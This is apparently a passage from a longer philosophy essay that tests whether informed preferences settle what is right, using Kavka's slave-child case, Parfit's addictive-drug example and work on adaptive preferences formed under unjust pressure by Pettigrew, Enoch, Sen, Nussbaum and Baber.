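In the same chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill says that giving someone life without "at least the ordinary chances of a desirable existence" is a crime against that person. In 1982, the philosopher Gregory Kavka described a case that makes it hard to say what the crime is. A couple signs a binding contract to conceive a child and hand him over at birth, as a slave, to a wealthy man who pays them $50,000. *The Ethics of Procreation* (Kazez, 2010) adds that they want the money for a yacht and that the master turns out to be reasonably enlightened. The child grows up with a life worth living and doesn't wish he had never been born.

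The couple seems to have harmed him terribly. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains, who a person is plausibly depends on which egg and sperm he came from. If the couple had refused the contract and had a child anyway, they would very probably have conceived at a different moment and had a different child. That child would have been free, but this one would never have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Parfit's energy policy, which lowers the quality of life without being worse for anyone, raises it too.

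Shentrup's test seems to permit the sale. The people subject to the outcome are the couple, the buyer and the child. The couple wants the yacht and the buyer wants a slave, and more information about the deal needn't change either preference. We can't ask the child in advance, so we ask him in hindsight. With full information, he knows he wouldn't exist if his parents had turned down the money. Since he thinks his life is worth living, he prefers that they took it. Everyone subject to the outcome would therefore choose it, so by Shentrup's principle it can't be unethical.

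Shentrup could object that the child would rather be free, and this preference does count against some of what happens to him. Keeping him as a slave fails the test, because his owner could free him on any day. Handing him over also fails if the parents could still back out once he is born. But Kavka made the contract binding, so the parents' real choice came before conception, when they had no option in which this child would be free.

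Shentrup also says that future people will have preferences only when they exist, and that until then only existing people's preferences count. This fits poorly with his appeal to hindsight. A child whose life will contain nothing but pain will wish in hindsight that his parents had never conceived him, so his conception fails the hindsight test. Yet if we count only the preferences of people who already exist, his parents do nothing wrong as long as nobody else minds.

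### Ways of condemning the sale

Shentrup points out that existing people often care deeply about their descendants. If the couple's neighbours would be appalled, then not everyone affected would choose the sale. But if they would be appalled because they think the sale is wrong, the objection is circular, like the appeal to public horror at Brandes's death. The couple could also keep the sale secret.

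Utilitarians can compare the two possible children without claiming that the sale is worse for either of them. Suppose a slave's life contains 20 units of well-being, a free child's life contains 80, and the deal gives the couple and the buyer 15 between them. The sale then produces 35 and an ordinary birth produces 80, so the couple should have the free child. Parfit reasons similarly about a fourteen-year-old girl who has a baby. He thinks the objection is that she could have given another child a better start later, not that she did something to the child she had. Parfit (2017) therefore rejects the principle that an act can't be wrong if it is worse for no one.

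This condemns the sale but awkwardly implies that having no child, which produces 0, is worse than having one and selling him. Utilitarians who maximise average well-being can avoid this result if the slave's 20 would lower the average. But by the same reasoning, nobody should have a very happy child in a population that is even happier.

Another possibility is a general rule against selling children, which would obviously do a lot of good. Tim Mulgan suggests that the best moral code for a society would teach people to ignore non-identity and treat their future child as the same person whatever they do. People would also believe that an act is wrong only if it is worse for someone, and the two mistakes would cancel out. Shentrup can't easily adopt this solution, because he regards rules as shortcuts and blames the rule when following it leads to a bad result.

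David Boonin accepts that the sale isn't wrong. He thinks our intuition misleads us because, ordinarily, a low quality of life usually means that somebody has made a person worse off. But philosophers who have thought about non-identity for years, and clearly distinguish having a low quality of life from being made worse off, often still believe such choices are wrong.

Most people would probably say that everyone has a right not to be a slave. Someone can violate a person's rights without leaving him worse off. In an example from James Woodward, an airline agent refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes, killing everyone aboard. The refusal saved Smith's life, but the agent still wronged him.

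Parfit replies that people can waive their rights. After a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, a middle-aged man whose mother was fourteen when he was born wrote an angry letter to *The Times*. His early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive. If we told him that his mother had violated his right to a good start, Parfit says, he could answer that he waived it.

David Velleman thinks that being glad to have been born doesn't waive a birthright, and he seems to be right about the slave child. Waiving a right is an act, and the child may never perform it. He can be glad that he exists and still hold his parents' bargain against them, just as Smith can be glad he missed the flight and still complain about the agent.

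The appeal to rights also applies to a different couple, who are slaves themselves, can't escape, and know that any child of theirs will be a slave. If creating a child who will be a slave violates his rights, they act wrongly by having one, which is hard to believe. Hallie Liberto's explanation avoids this problem. She holds that the first couple exploits the child unfairly, and the enslaved parents don't profit from their child's slavery. Kavka similarly proposed extending Kant's ban on using people merely as means to cover creating people merely as means. On both explanations, the sale is wrong however the child feels about it, so someone who thinks that only informed preferences make acts right or wrong can't accept either.

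### A drug that creates the desire it satisfies

The child's gladness is also suspicious because the sale produced it. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, imagines telling you that he will improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will wake up every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which he will always supply. The desire isn't painful unless you wait more than an hour, the injection gives no pleasure, and the rest of your life is unchanged.

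A theory that adds up all your satisfied desires implies that Parfit has benefited you. If each morning's desire has a strength of 10, thirty years of injections satisfy desires worth about 110,000, while your wish not to be an addict might have a strength of only 1,000. Parfit finds it implausible that this benefits you at all. We can't fix the theory by ignoring desires you would prefer not to have, because a person in agony would prefer not to have her desire for the pain to stop, and that desire plainly counts. Parfit would rather count only "global" preferences, which concern a person's life as a whole or some large part of it. You would prefer not to become an addict, and once addicted you would prefer a cure, so on this view the injections don't benefit you.

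An act can create global approval too. Imagine a drug that makes Daniel delighted to be a slave. At thirty-five he knows everything about his life, including what the drug did, and he wouldn't change any of it. If approval in hindsight were enough, his owner could make it right to enslave him by drugging him. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* considers a pill that would make a happy person abandon her career and loved ones but leave her more satisfied over her lifetime, and argues that if she prefers not to take it, taking it could be worse for her. Also requiring approval beforehand protects both her and Daniel, if she would have refused the pill and he would have refused the drug.

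Hindsight can mislead us even without drugs. Parfit supposes that he stays home to read *King Lear* instead of going to a party, and never regrets it. He wouldn't have regretted going to the party either. If not regretting his choice showed that he had chosen the better evening, each evening would be better than the other. Parfit therefore also counts the preferences he would have had if he had chosen differently, and asks which evening he would have been more glad about.

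We can't make that comparison for the slave child, because he would not have existed, and so would have had no preferences, if his parents had refused the contract. Nor can we discount his gladness merely because their act produced it, since every child's wishes depend on his parents having conceived him. Unlike Daniel, whose existing wishes the drug overrides, the child had no earlier wishes to override. His gladness is good evidence that his life is worth living, but much weaker evidence that his parents treated him properly, because he could have been just as glad to exist whatever they had planned to do with him.

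### Infants and animals

A newborn already exists and has preferences, but nobody can inform her. She wants warmth and milk, and she doesn't want an injection. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* explains that Mill allows some interference when a person's decision is defective, and that young children lack the knowledge and experience to make meaningful choices. This helps explain why adults may decide for her, but not what they should decide. We could ask what she will think at twenty, when she will probably be glad that a doctor vaccinated her. But her upbringing will shape what she values by then, and a baby who dies within weeks has no later self to consult.

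Animals never reach an age at which we could ask them. Railton's method would need a Calf-Plus, but a calf that understood the meat trade would hardly be a calf. Velleman's worry that different ways of enlarging a mind lead to different advice is even more serious here than it was for Hannah. It seems more sensible for an informed human to work out what would satisfy the calf's actual preferences. This approach gives clear answers about pain and hunger, but not about a painless death, since a calf may have no preferences about next year.

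Animals are a problem for the sufficiency claim. If "everyone it affects" covers only those who could become fully informed, the claim implies that a man alone with a stray dog may torture it for fun, because only his choice counts. If it also covers the dog, we have to say what a fully informed dog would choose before we can apply the claim to how we treat dogs.

Utilitarians can drop the requirement that preferences be informed and count the dog's aversion to pain directly. Jeremy Bentham wrote that the question is not whether animals can reason or talk but whether they can suffer, and Peter Singer gives their interests the same weight as similar human interests. Killing is a harder case for a preference utilitarian. Singer has argued that if an animal has no preferences about its future, a farmer who kills it painlessly may be able to make up for the loss by raising another equally happy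 one. The calf's position then resembles the slave child's, since it exists only because the farmer planned to sell it.

Kant thought that animals lack reason and that we may use them as means. He condemned cruelty to them mainly because it dulls our sympathy for other people, so on his view the dog's pain isn't the basic reason the man acts wrongly. Korsgaard tries to correct this in *Fellow Creatures* (2018). She argues that when we treat our own good as important, we value something we have as animals and not only as rational beings, so we should treat other animals as ends too.

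Kant gave babies a much stronger position. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he says that because parents bring a person into the world without her consent, they owe it to her to make her content with her condition as far as they can. They may not treat her as their property. The couple with the yacht had this duty to their child, and his later gladness doesn't show that they fulfilled it.

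## The reluctant parent and the self-denying host: preferences formed under unjust pressure

Daniel's owner would need a drug to make him delighted to be a slave, but an ordinary upbringing can also produce preferences that suit other people. For example, a host might want others to have whatever they want because her family punished her as a child whenever she wanted something for herself. When a guest admires an ornament on her shelf, she sincerely offers it as a gift.

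The philosopher Richard Pettigrew discusses this case in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, on the Blog of the APA. He thinks the guest would do wrong to take the ornament, though less wrong than if the host had never offered it. The host isn't mistaken about the ornament, nobody is threatening her now, and there is nothing bad about wanting to be generous. If something is wrong with her preference, it must be how she came to have it. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when narrow or unjust options have shaped it.

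### Three people who say yes

Pettigrew's second case is a patient with an illness that will leave him unable to work. Experimental surgery might cure or kill him. He agrees to it because films, school lessons, politicians and his parents have taught him that only productive lives have value. Pettigrew suspects that this consent isn't completely effective either, and that a surgeon who operates therefore doesn't act well.

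Holt, in the third case, has never wanted children. Holt's society punishes childless people with stigma and material disadvantages, and Holt's partner adds to the pressure until Holt gives in and has a child. Raising the child then changes how Holt sees parenthood. Holt used to find imaginative play dull and correcting a child authoritarian, but now sees play as a way of forming a bond and correction as a way of helping the child discover who they want to be. If Holt later agrees to have another child, Pettigrew thinks this consent is fully effective.

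Unjust pressure lies behind all three preferences, so it can't by itself explain why only Holt's consent is fully effective. Pettigrew looks instead at how each preference was formed. The host came to want what her family demanded because a child who really has the required wishes won't slip up and be punished. The patient took a belief about which lives are valuable from the only sources he had, and it became his own preference. Holt paid close attention to parenthood itself. Pettigrew compares her with the woman in Iris Murdoch's example who at first finds her daughter-in-law unpolished and undignified but, after reflecting more carefully, sees her as refreshingly simple and spontaneous.

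Pettigrew thinks these mechanisms differ in how much room and how many resources they leave for a person's free agency. Threats left the host little room to decide what to want. The patient had room but lacked resources, such as other ways of thinking about what makes a life worthwhile. Society forced Holt into contact with a child and then left Holt to make up their own mind.

This criterion is harder to apply to someone who has paid close attention to only one kind of life. Suppose Irene's parents take her out of school at fourteen to nurse her grandmother. She resents it at first but notices how much small kindnesses matter and comes to love the work. At thirty she agrees to nurse an aunt without pay. She has attended to nursing as carefully as Holt attended to parenthood, so her consent seems fully effective. But a preference ranks one thing above another, and Irene knows almost nothing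 about the lives she ranks below nursing, whereas Holt had years of childless life to compare with parenthood. Perhaps Irene, like the patient, lacks resources. If so, attention to what she prefers isn't enough, and she also needs some acquaintance with the alternatives.

It may also be hard to tell which mechanism produced the preference. Pettigrew treats rationalising a past decision as a separate way of forming preferences. But a parent who can't give a child back has a strong motive to rationalise, and Holt may not know whether play turned out to be rewarding or whether it was just too painful to keep finding it dull.

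### Sour grapes and dirty water

The term "adaptive preferences" comes from Elster (1982), in *Sour grapes*. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. He stopped wanting the grapes only because he couldn't have them, so his preference is a poor justification for keeping them from him. Yet a utilitarian who counts satisfied wants seems to have no reason to give him the grapes, since he doesn't want them. Elster argues that if people's options have shaped their wants, we can't simply use those wants to show that the options are acceptable.

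The fox is an easy case for an informed-preference theorist, because he has a false belief about how the grapes taste. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, describes a case that doesn't depend on such a mistake. A teenager wants above all to compose great music, learns that she lacks the talent, and takes up philosophy, her second choice. Her preferences needn't have changed. They have adapted only if she would now choose philosophy even if she could be a great composer, although she has learned nothing new about how worthwhile either career is. Her life may well go better if they have adapted. Adapting to what is possible is often sensible, so we need a further reason to worry about the host.

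The economist Amartya Sen argues that people can adapt to deprivation in ways that hide it. In *The Standard of Living* (1985), he imagines someone poor, exploited, overworked and ill whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with his lot. He finds it impossible to believe that this person is doing well just because he is satisfied. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987), Sen adds that people without hope may limit their desires to what seems feasible, which saves them from disappointment, and that acute inequalities often survive "by making allies out of the deprived".

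Preferences formed under unjust pressure are a serious problem for anyone who decides what is right by adding up preferences. Suppose a clinic has one place left and two equally ill patients. A rich man wants it with a strength of 10, while a poor woman who has learned to expect nothing wants it with a strength of 3. Adding up their preferences gives the place to the man because the woman's life has already been worse than his.

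The philosopher Martha Nussbaum talked with severely malnourished women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this. After a government programme to raise their awareness, they began to demand clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum concluded that the programme had challenged their "entrenched preferences and satisfactions".

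But being content with something isn't the same as preferring it. Enoch mentions research, which he takes from Railton, on people with colostomies. Those with a permanent one report being happier than they had expected, and happier than people with a temporary one, but they would still rather live without it. Sen's overworked man may likewise be content and still prefer an easier life. His contentment is a serious problem for someone who thinks a person's good is happiness, but a preference theorist can ask what he would choose if he knew he could have more rest.

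### Whether the women's preferences changed

In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, Baber (2017) defends preference utilitarianism by defining a person's preferences as what she would choose after due deliberation with all the relevant information, whether or not she craves it. A dieter may have stopped craving cheese but would happily eat it if it weren't fattening. The women in Andhra Pradesh had never seen anything improve, so they saw no point in getting upset. They probably would never have told anyone they preferred dirty water, and when they learned that something better was possible, they asked for it.

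Baber gives a similar explanation of why Vasanti, another woman Nussbaum describes, stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She ranked her options like this:

1. a home and no beatings
2. a home and occasional beatings
3. no beatings and no home

Vasanti reasonably believed that she could have only the second or the third. When her own family unexpectedly took her back, she left her husband. Baber contrasts her with some hostages in a 1973 Stockholm bank robbery, who became attached to their captors, rejected help and, even after being freed, defended them. Their preferences really had changed, and Baber thinks such changes are rare.

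Baber also cites surveys of attitudes to wife-beating. In Nigeria, 44% of women said in 2003 that it was all right for a husband to beat his wife, and 21% said so in 2013. In Benin the figure fell from 39% to 10% over a similar period. In a study that Baber quotes, education and household wealth were the most consistent predictors of rejecting the practice. Baber suggests that many women had been reporting the local rules, and answered differently once they knew that people elsewhere had other rules. The figures fit this explanation, but a change in the women's values would fit them equally well. The women were asked when beating was justified, not what they would choose for themselves.

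If Baber is right about most deprived people, informed preference handles Sen's and Nussbaum's examples rather well. The idealised Vasanti knows that her family will take her in, so she would want the actual Vasanti to leave. But if we say that a woman who accepts a new option preferred it all along, and that a woman who refuses it must need more information, no evidence could count against us. Baber avoids this problem by allowing that some women might prefer a code that subordinates them even if they knew everything relevant, and those women are the difficult case for a preference theorist.

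### The wife who wants only to serve

Thomas Hill described such a woman in an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* quotes. She buys the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants, and moves to a new city for his job, giving little weight to her own friendships. Unlike Vasanti, she isn't making a bargain, and her husband doesn't give way to her on other matters. She rarely forms interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his.

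In *Servility and self-respect*, Hill (1991) finds the case puzzling because she sacrifices only her own interests, so nobody seems to have a right to complain. He explores the Kantian idea that she owes it to herself not to be servile. In *Self-respect reconsidered* (1991), he describes the fault as a failure to appreciate her equal basic rights, either because she is unaware of her equal status or because she values it too little.

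Information alone may not correct either failure, because the idealised self learns only non-moral facts. We can tell the wife how other couples live, what the divorce laws are, how many hours she works and how her mother trained her to defer. But we can't tell her that she is her husband's moral equal, or how much she should care about that, because those are moral facts. She could learn every non-moral fact and still sincerely want to serve him.

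Learning where a preference came from doesn't always weaken it, either. A man may know that he loves hymns only because his parents took him to church, and love them just as much. The host may know exactly why she is so generous, and stay just as generous. The patient's belief that unproductive lives are worthless also isn't a mistake about a non-moral fact. Meeting people who can't work but live well might change his mind. If it doesn't, his idealised self will still want the surgery.

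We might ask instead whether the wife approves of her own preference. Harry Frankfurt held that a preference is autonomous if the person wholeheartedly identifies with it. Andrea Westlund points out that the wife seems to do so. Enoch discusses a woman in a highly conservative society who goes hungry so that her husband can eat more than he needs. If she wants to do this, wants to want it, and has no rebellious desire at any level, Enoch thinks she is less autonomous, because the oppression has gone deeper.

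### Accepting the preference or examining its history

A preference theorist could accept what the wife wants. If she and her husband would both choose the move with full information, and it affects nobody else, the sufficiency claim implies that he does nothing wrong by letting her give up her friends. This at least takes her at her word. But it also implies that a husband who trains his wife to want nothing for herself does nothing wrong if he gives her nothing afterwards.

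A theorist who adds up only people's preferences about their own lives may reach a different verdict. If the wife's preference for keeping her friendships has a strength of 30 and her husband's preference for the new job has a strength of 10, the couple should stay. But the wife in Hill's example hardly forms preferences about her own life. If her preference for keeping her friendships has a strength of only 5, the couple should move, and the theorist has the same problem as with the two patients at the clinic.

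Another option is to count only preferences with an acceptable history. Enoch proposes that a preference is less than fully autonomous if an injustice towards the person shaped it in the right sort of way. The fox suffers no injustice when the grapes are simply out of reach. But if someone took away grapes that were rightfully his and he then stopped wanting them, his new preference would be defective. Enoch includes "in the right sort of way" because an injustice can lead to a preference without making it less autonomous. A man whose kidnapper locks him in a room with a piano may learn to love playing, and this love is fully his own, even though he wouldn't have it if nobody had kidnapped him.

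Enoch thinks the hungry woman's preference could be autonomous if nobody expected wives to go hungry and she went hungry purely out of love. He therefore doesn't object to what she prefers in itself. Pettigrew similarly thinks generosity can be admirable in someone whose childhood differed from the host's.

However, in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, Pettigrew (2024) thinks injustice can also shape preferences we have no reason to distrust. He describes a gay man who likes to solve his problems alone but lives in a severely homophobic society. The man can't stop the attacks and police intimidation by himself, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. Over time he comes to value working with them so much that he would choose it even if he could succeed alone. Oppression directly shaped this preference, but it is hard to believe that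 this makes his activism any less his own.

That example supports Pettigrew's later focus on mechanisms, which may also seem more useful to a preference theorist. She could perhaps describe room and resources in purely psychological terms, by asking what threats a person faced and what other ways of living they knew about. But suppose Tom's parents punished him whenever he hit his sister or grabbed her toys. He came to prefer sharing to stay out of trouble, and as an adult he offers a guest an ornament. His preference has the same kind of origin as the host's, yet few people would think the guest wrongs Tom by accepting it.

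The obvious difference is that Tom's parents treated him justly and the host's family didn't. Pettigrew can appeal to this difference because he limits his claim to unjust pressure and leaves open why the injustice matters. Someone who wants to reduce rightness to informed preference has to explain why it matters. If she distinguishes Tom from the host by appealing to justice, she is using a moral standard to decide which preferences count. If she ignores justice and excludes every preference people formed to avoid punishment, she has to exclude Tom's too, along with many of the preferences that make people considerate.

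She might hope to explain justice itself in terms of preferences, but Pettigrew shows how this could become circular. He imagines a society that offers women caring roles and men roles that reward self-interest. Each group comes to prefer the roles it gets, though not extremely. Whether the society is oppressive seems to depend partly on whether it satisfies the preferences that aren't adaptive in the bad way. But on Enoch's account, whether these preferences are adaptive in the bad way depends on whether the society is oppressive. Pettigrew worries that there may then be no fact about either.

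Enoch can answer that people have rights regardless of what they prefer, since he believes in moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. A preference theorist would have to give up the reduction to say this.

### Trying the alternatives

The remaining option is to ask what someone would want after living with the alternatives. The wife might spend two years in her own flat, with a job and nobody to serve, before we ask what she prefers. This would teach her things that no description could, and a similar trial would give Irene something to compare with nursing. This approach also doesn't require a theory of justice. Trying one or two alternatives is much less demanding than living every possible life and judging between them, which may be impossible.

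Two years may not undo a lifetime of training, though. A theorist who keeps extending the trial until the wife wants independence has decided the answer in advance. But if the theorist fixes the length beforehand and the wife still happily goes back to serving, the theorist has to accept that preference.

Holt didn't want a child before having one, but did afterwards. If the preference that follows experience settles what is good for Holt, the partner who pressed Holt into parenthood seems to have done Holt a favour. The theorist can count the pressure as a harm, as she could Clara's being held down for surgery, but enough joy in the child would outweigh it. Most of us would say that the partner treated Holt badly however well things turned out. Pettigrew's verdict doesn't conflict with this, because he says only that Holt's *later* consent is fully effective. Living with a child also creates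 an attachment to that particular child, as well as informing the parent, so we can't treat Holt's new preference simply as the old one with better information.

### Taking people at their word

Even if we could identify defective preferences, we would still have to decide how to treat the people who have them. Serene Khader thinks that theorists have been too quick to see oppressed women as victims of backward cultures. According to *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she wants us to treat them as agents who choose reasonably among limited options. She thinks adaptive preferences are faulty because they don't lead to flourishing lives, not because the women lack autonomy. This avoids some of the condescension, but unlike Baber's defence, it relies on an idea of flourishing that doesn't come from the women's preferences.

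Uma Narayan makes a similar point about women in an Indian Muslim community, the Sufi Pirzadi, who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they readily acknowledge that this limits their education and movement and makes them depend on men, but they also say it gives them a reputation for modesty and a higher standing than other Muslim women. Narayan objects to calling such women "compliant dupes of patriarchy". They may understand the costs and benefits better than their critics do.

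Enoch agrees that someone who chooses the best of several bad options needn't have an adaptive preference. He says that taking that option away while leaving everything else as it was adds insult to injury. Even when a preference is adaptive, the decision still belongs to the person who makes it. Enoch's distinction between sovereignty and non-alienation helps here, because injustice may have shaped what the host wants without taking away her final say over the ornament.

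Her guest can politely decline, and she will lose very little. But if everyone who knew about her childhood refused her presents, she would lose the ability to give as other people do, because of something her family did to her. Turning the patient away would harm him much more, since he would stay ill. His surgeon could first introduce him to people who live well with the same illness, then operate if he still wants the surgery. That would give him some of the resources his upbringing denied him and leave the decision with him. But it would take time, and he may become too ill to benefit.
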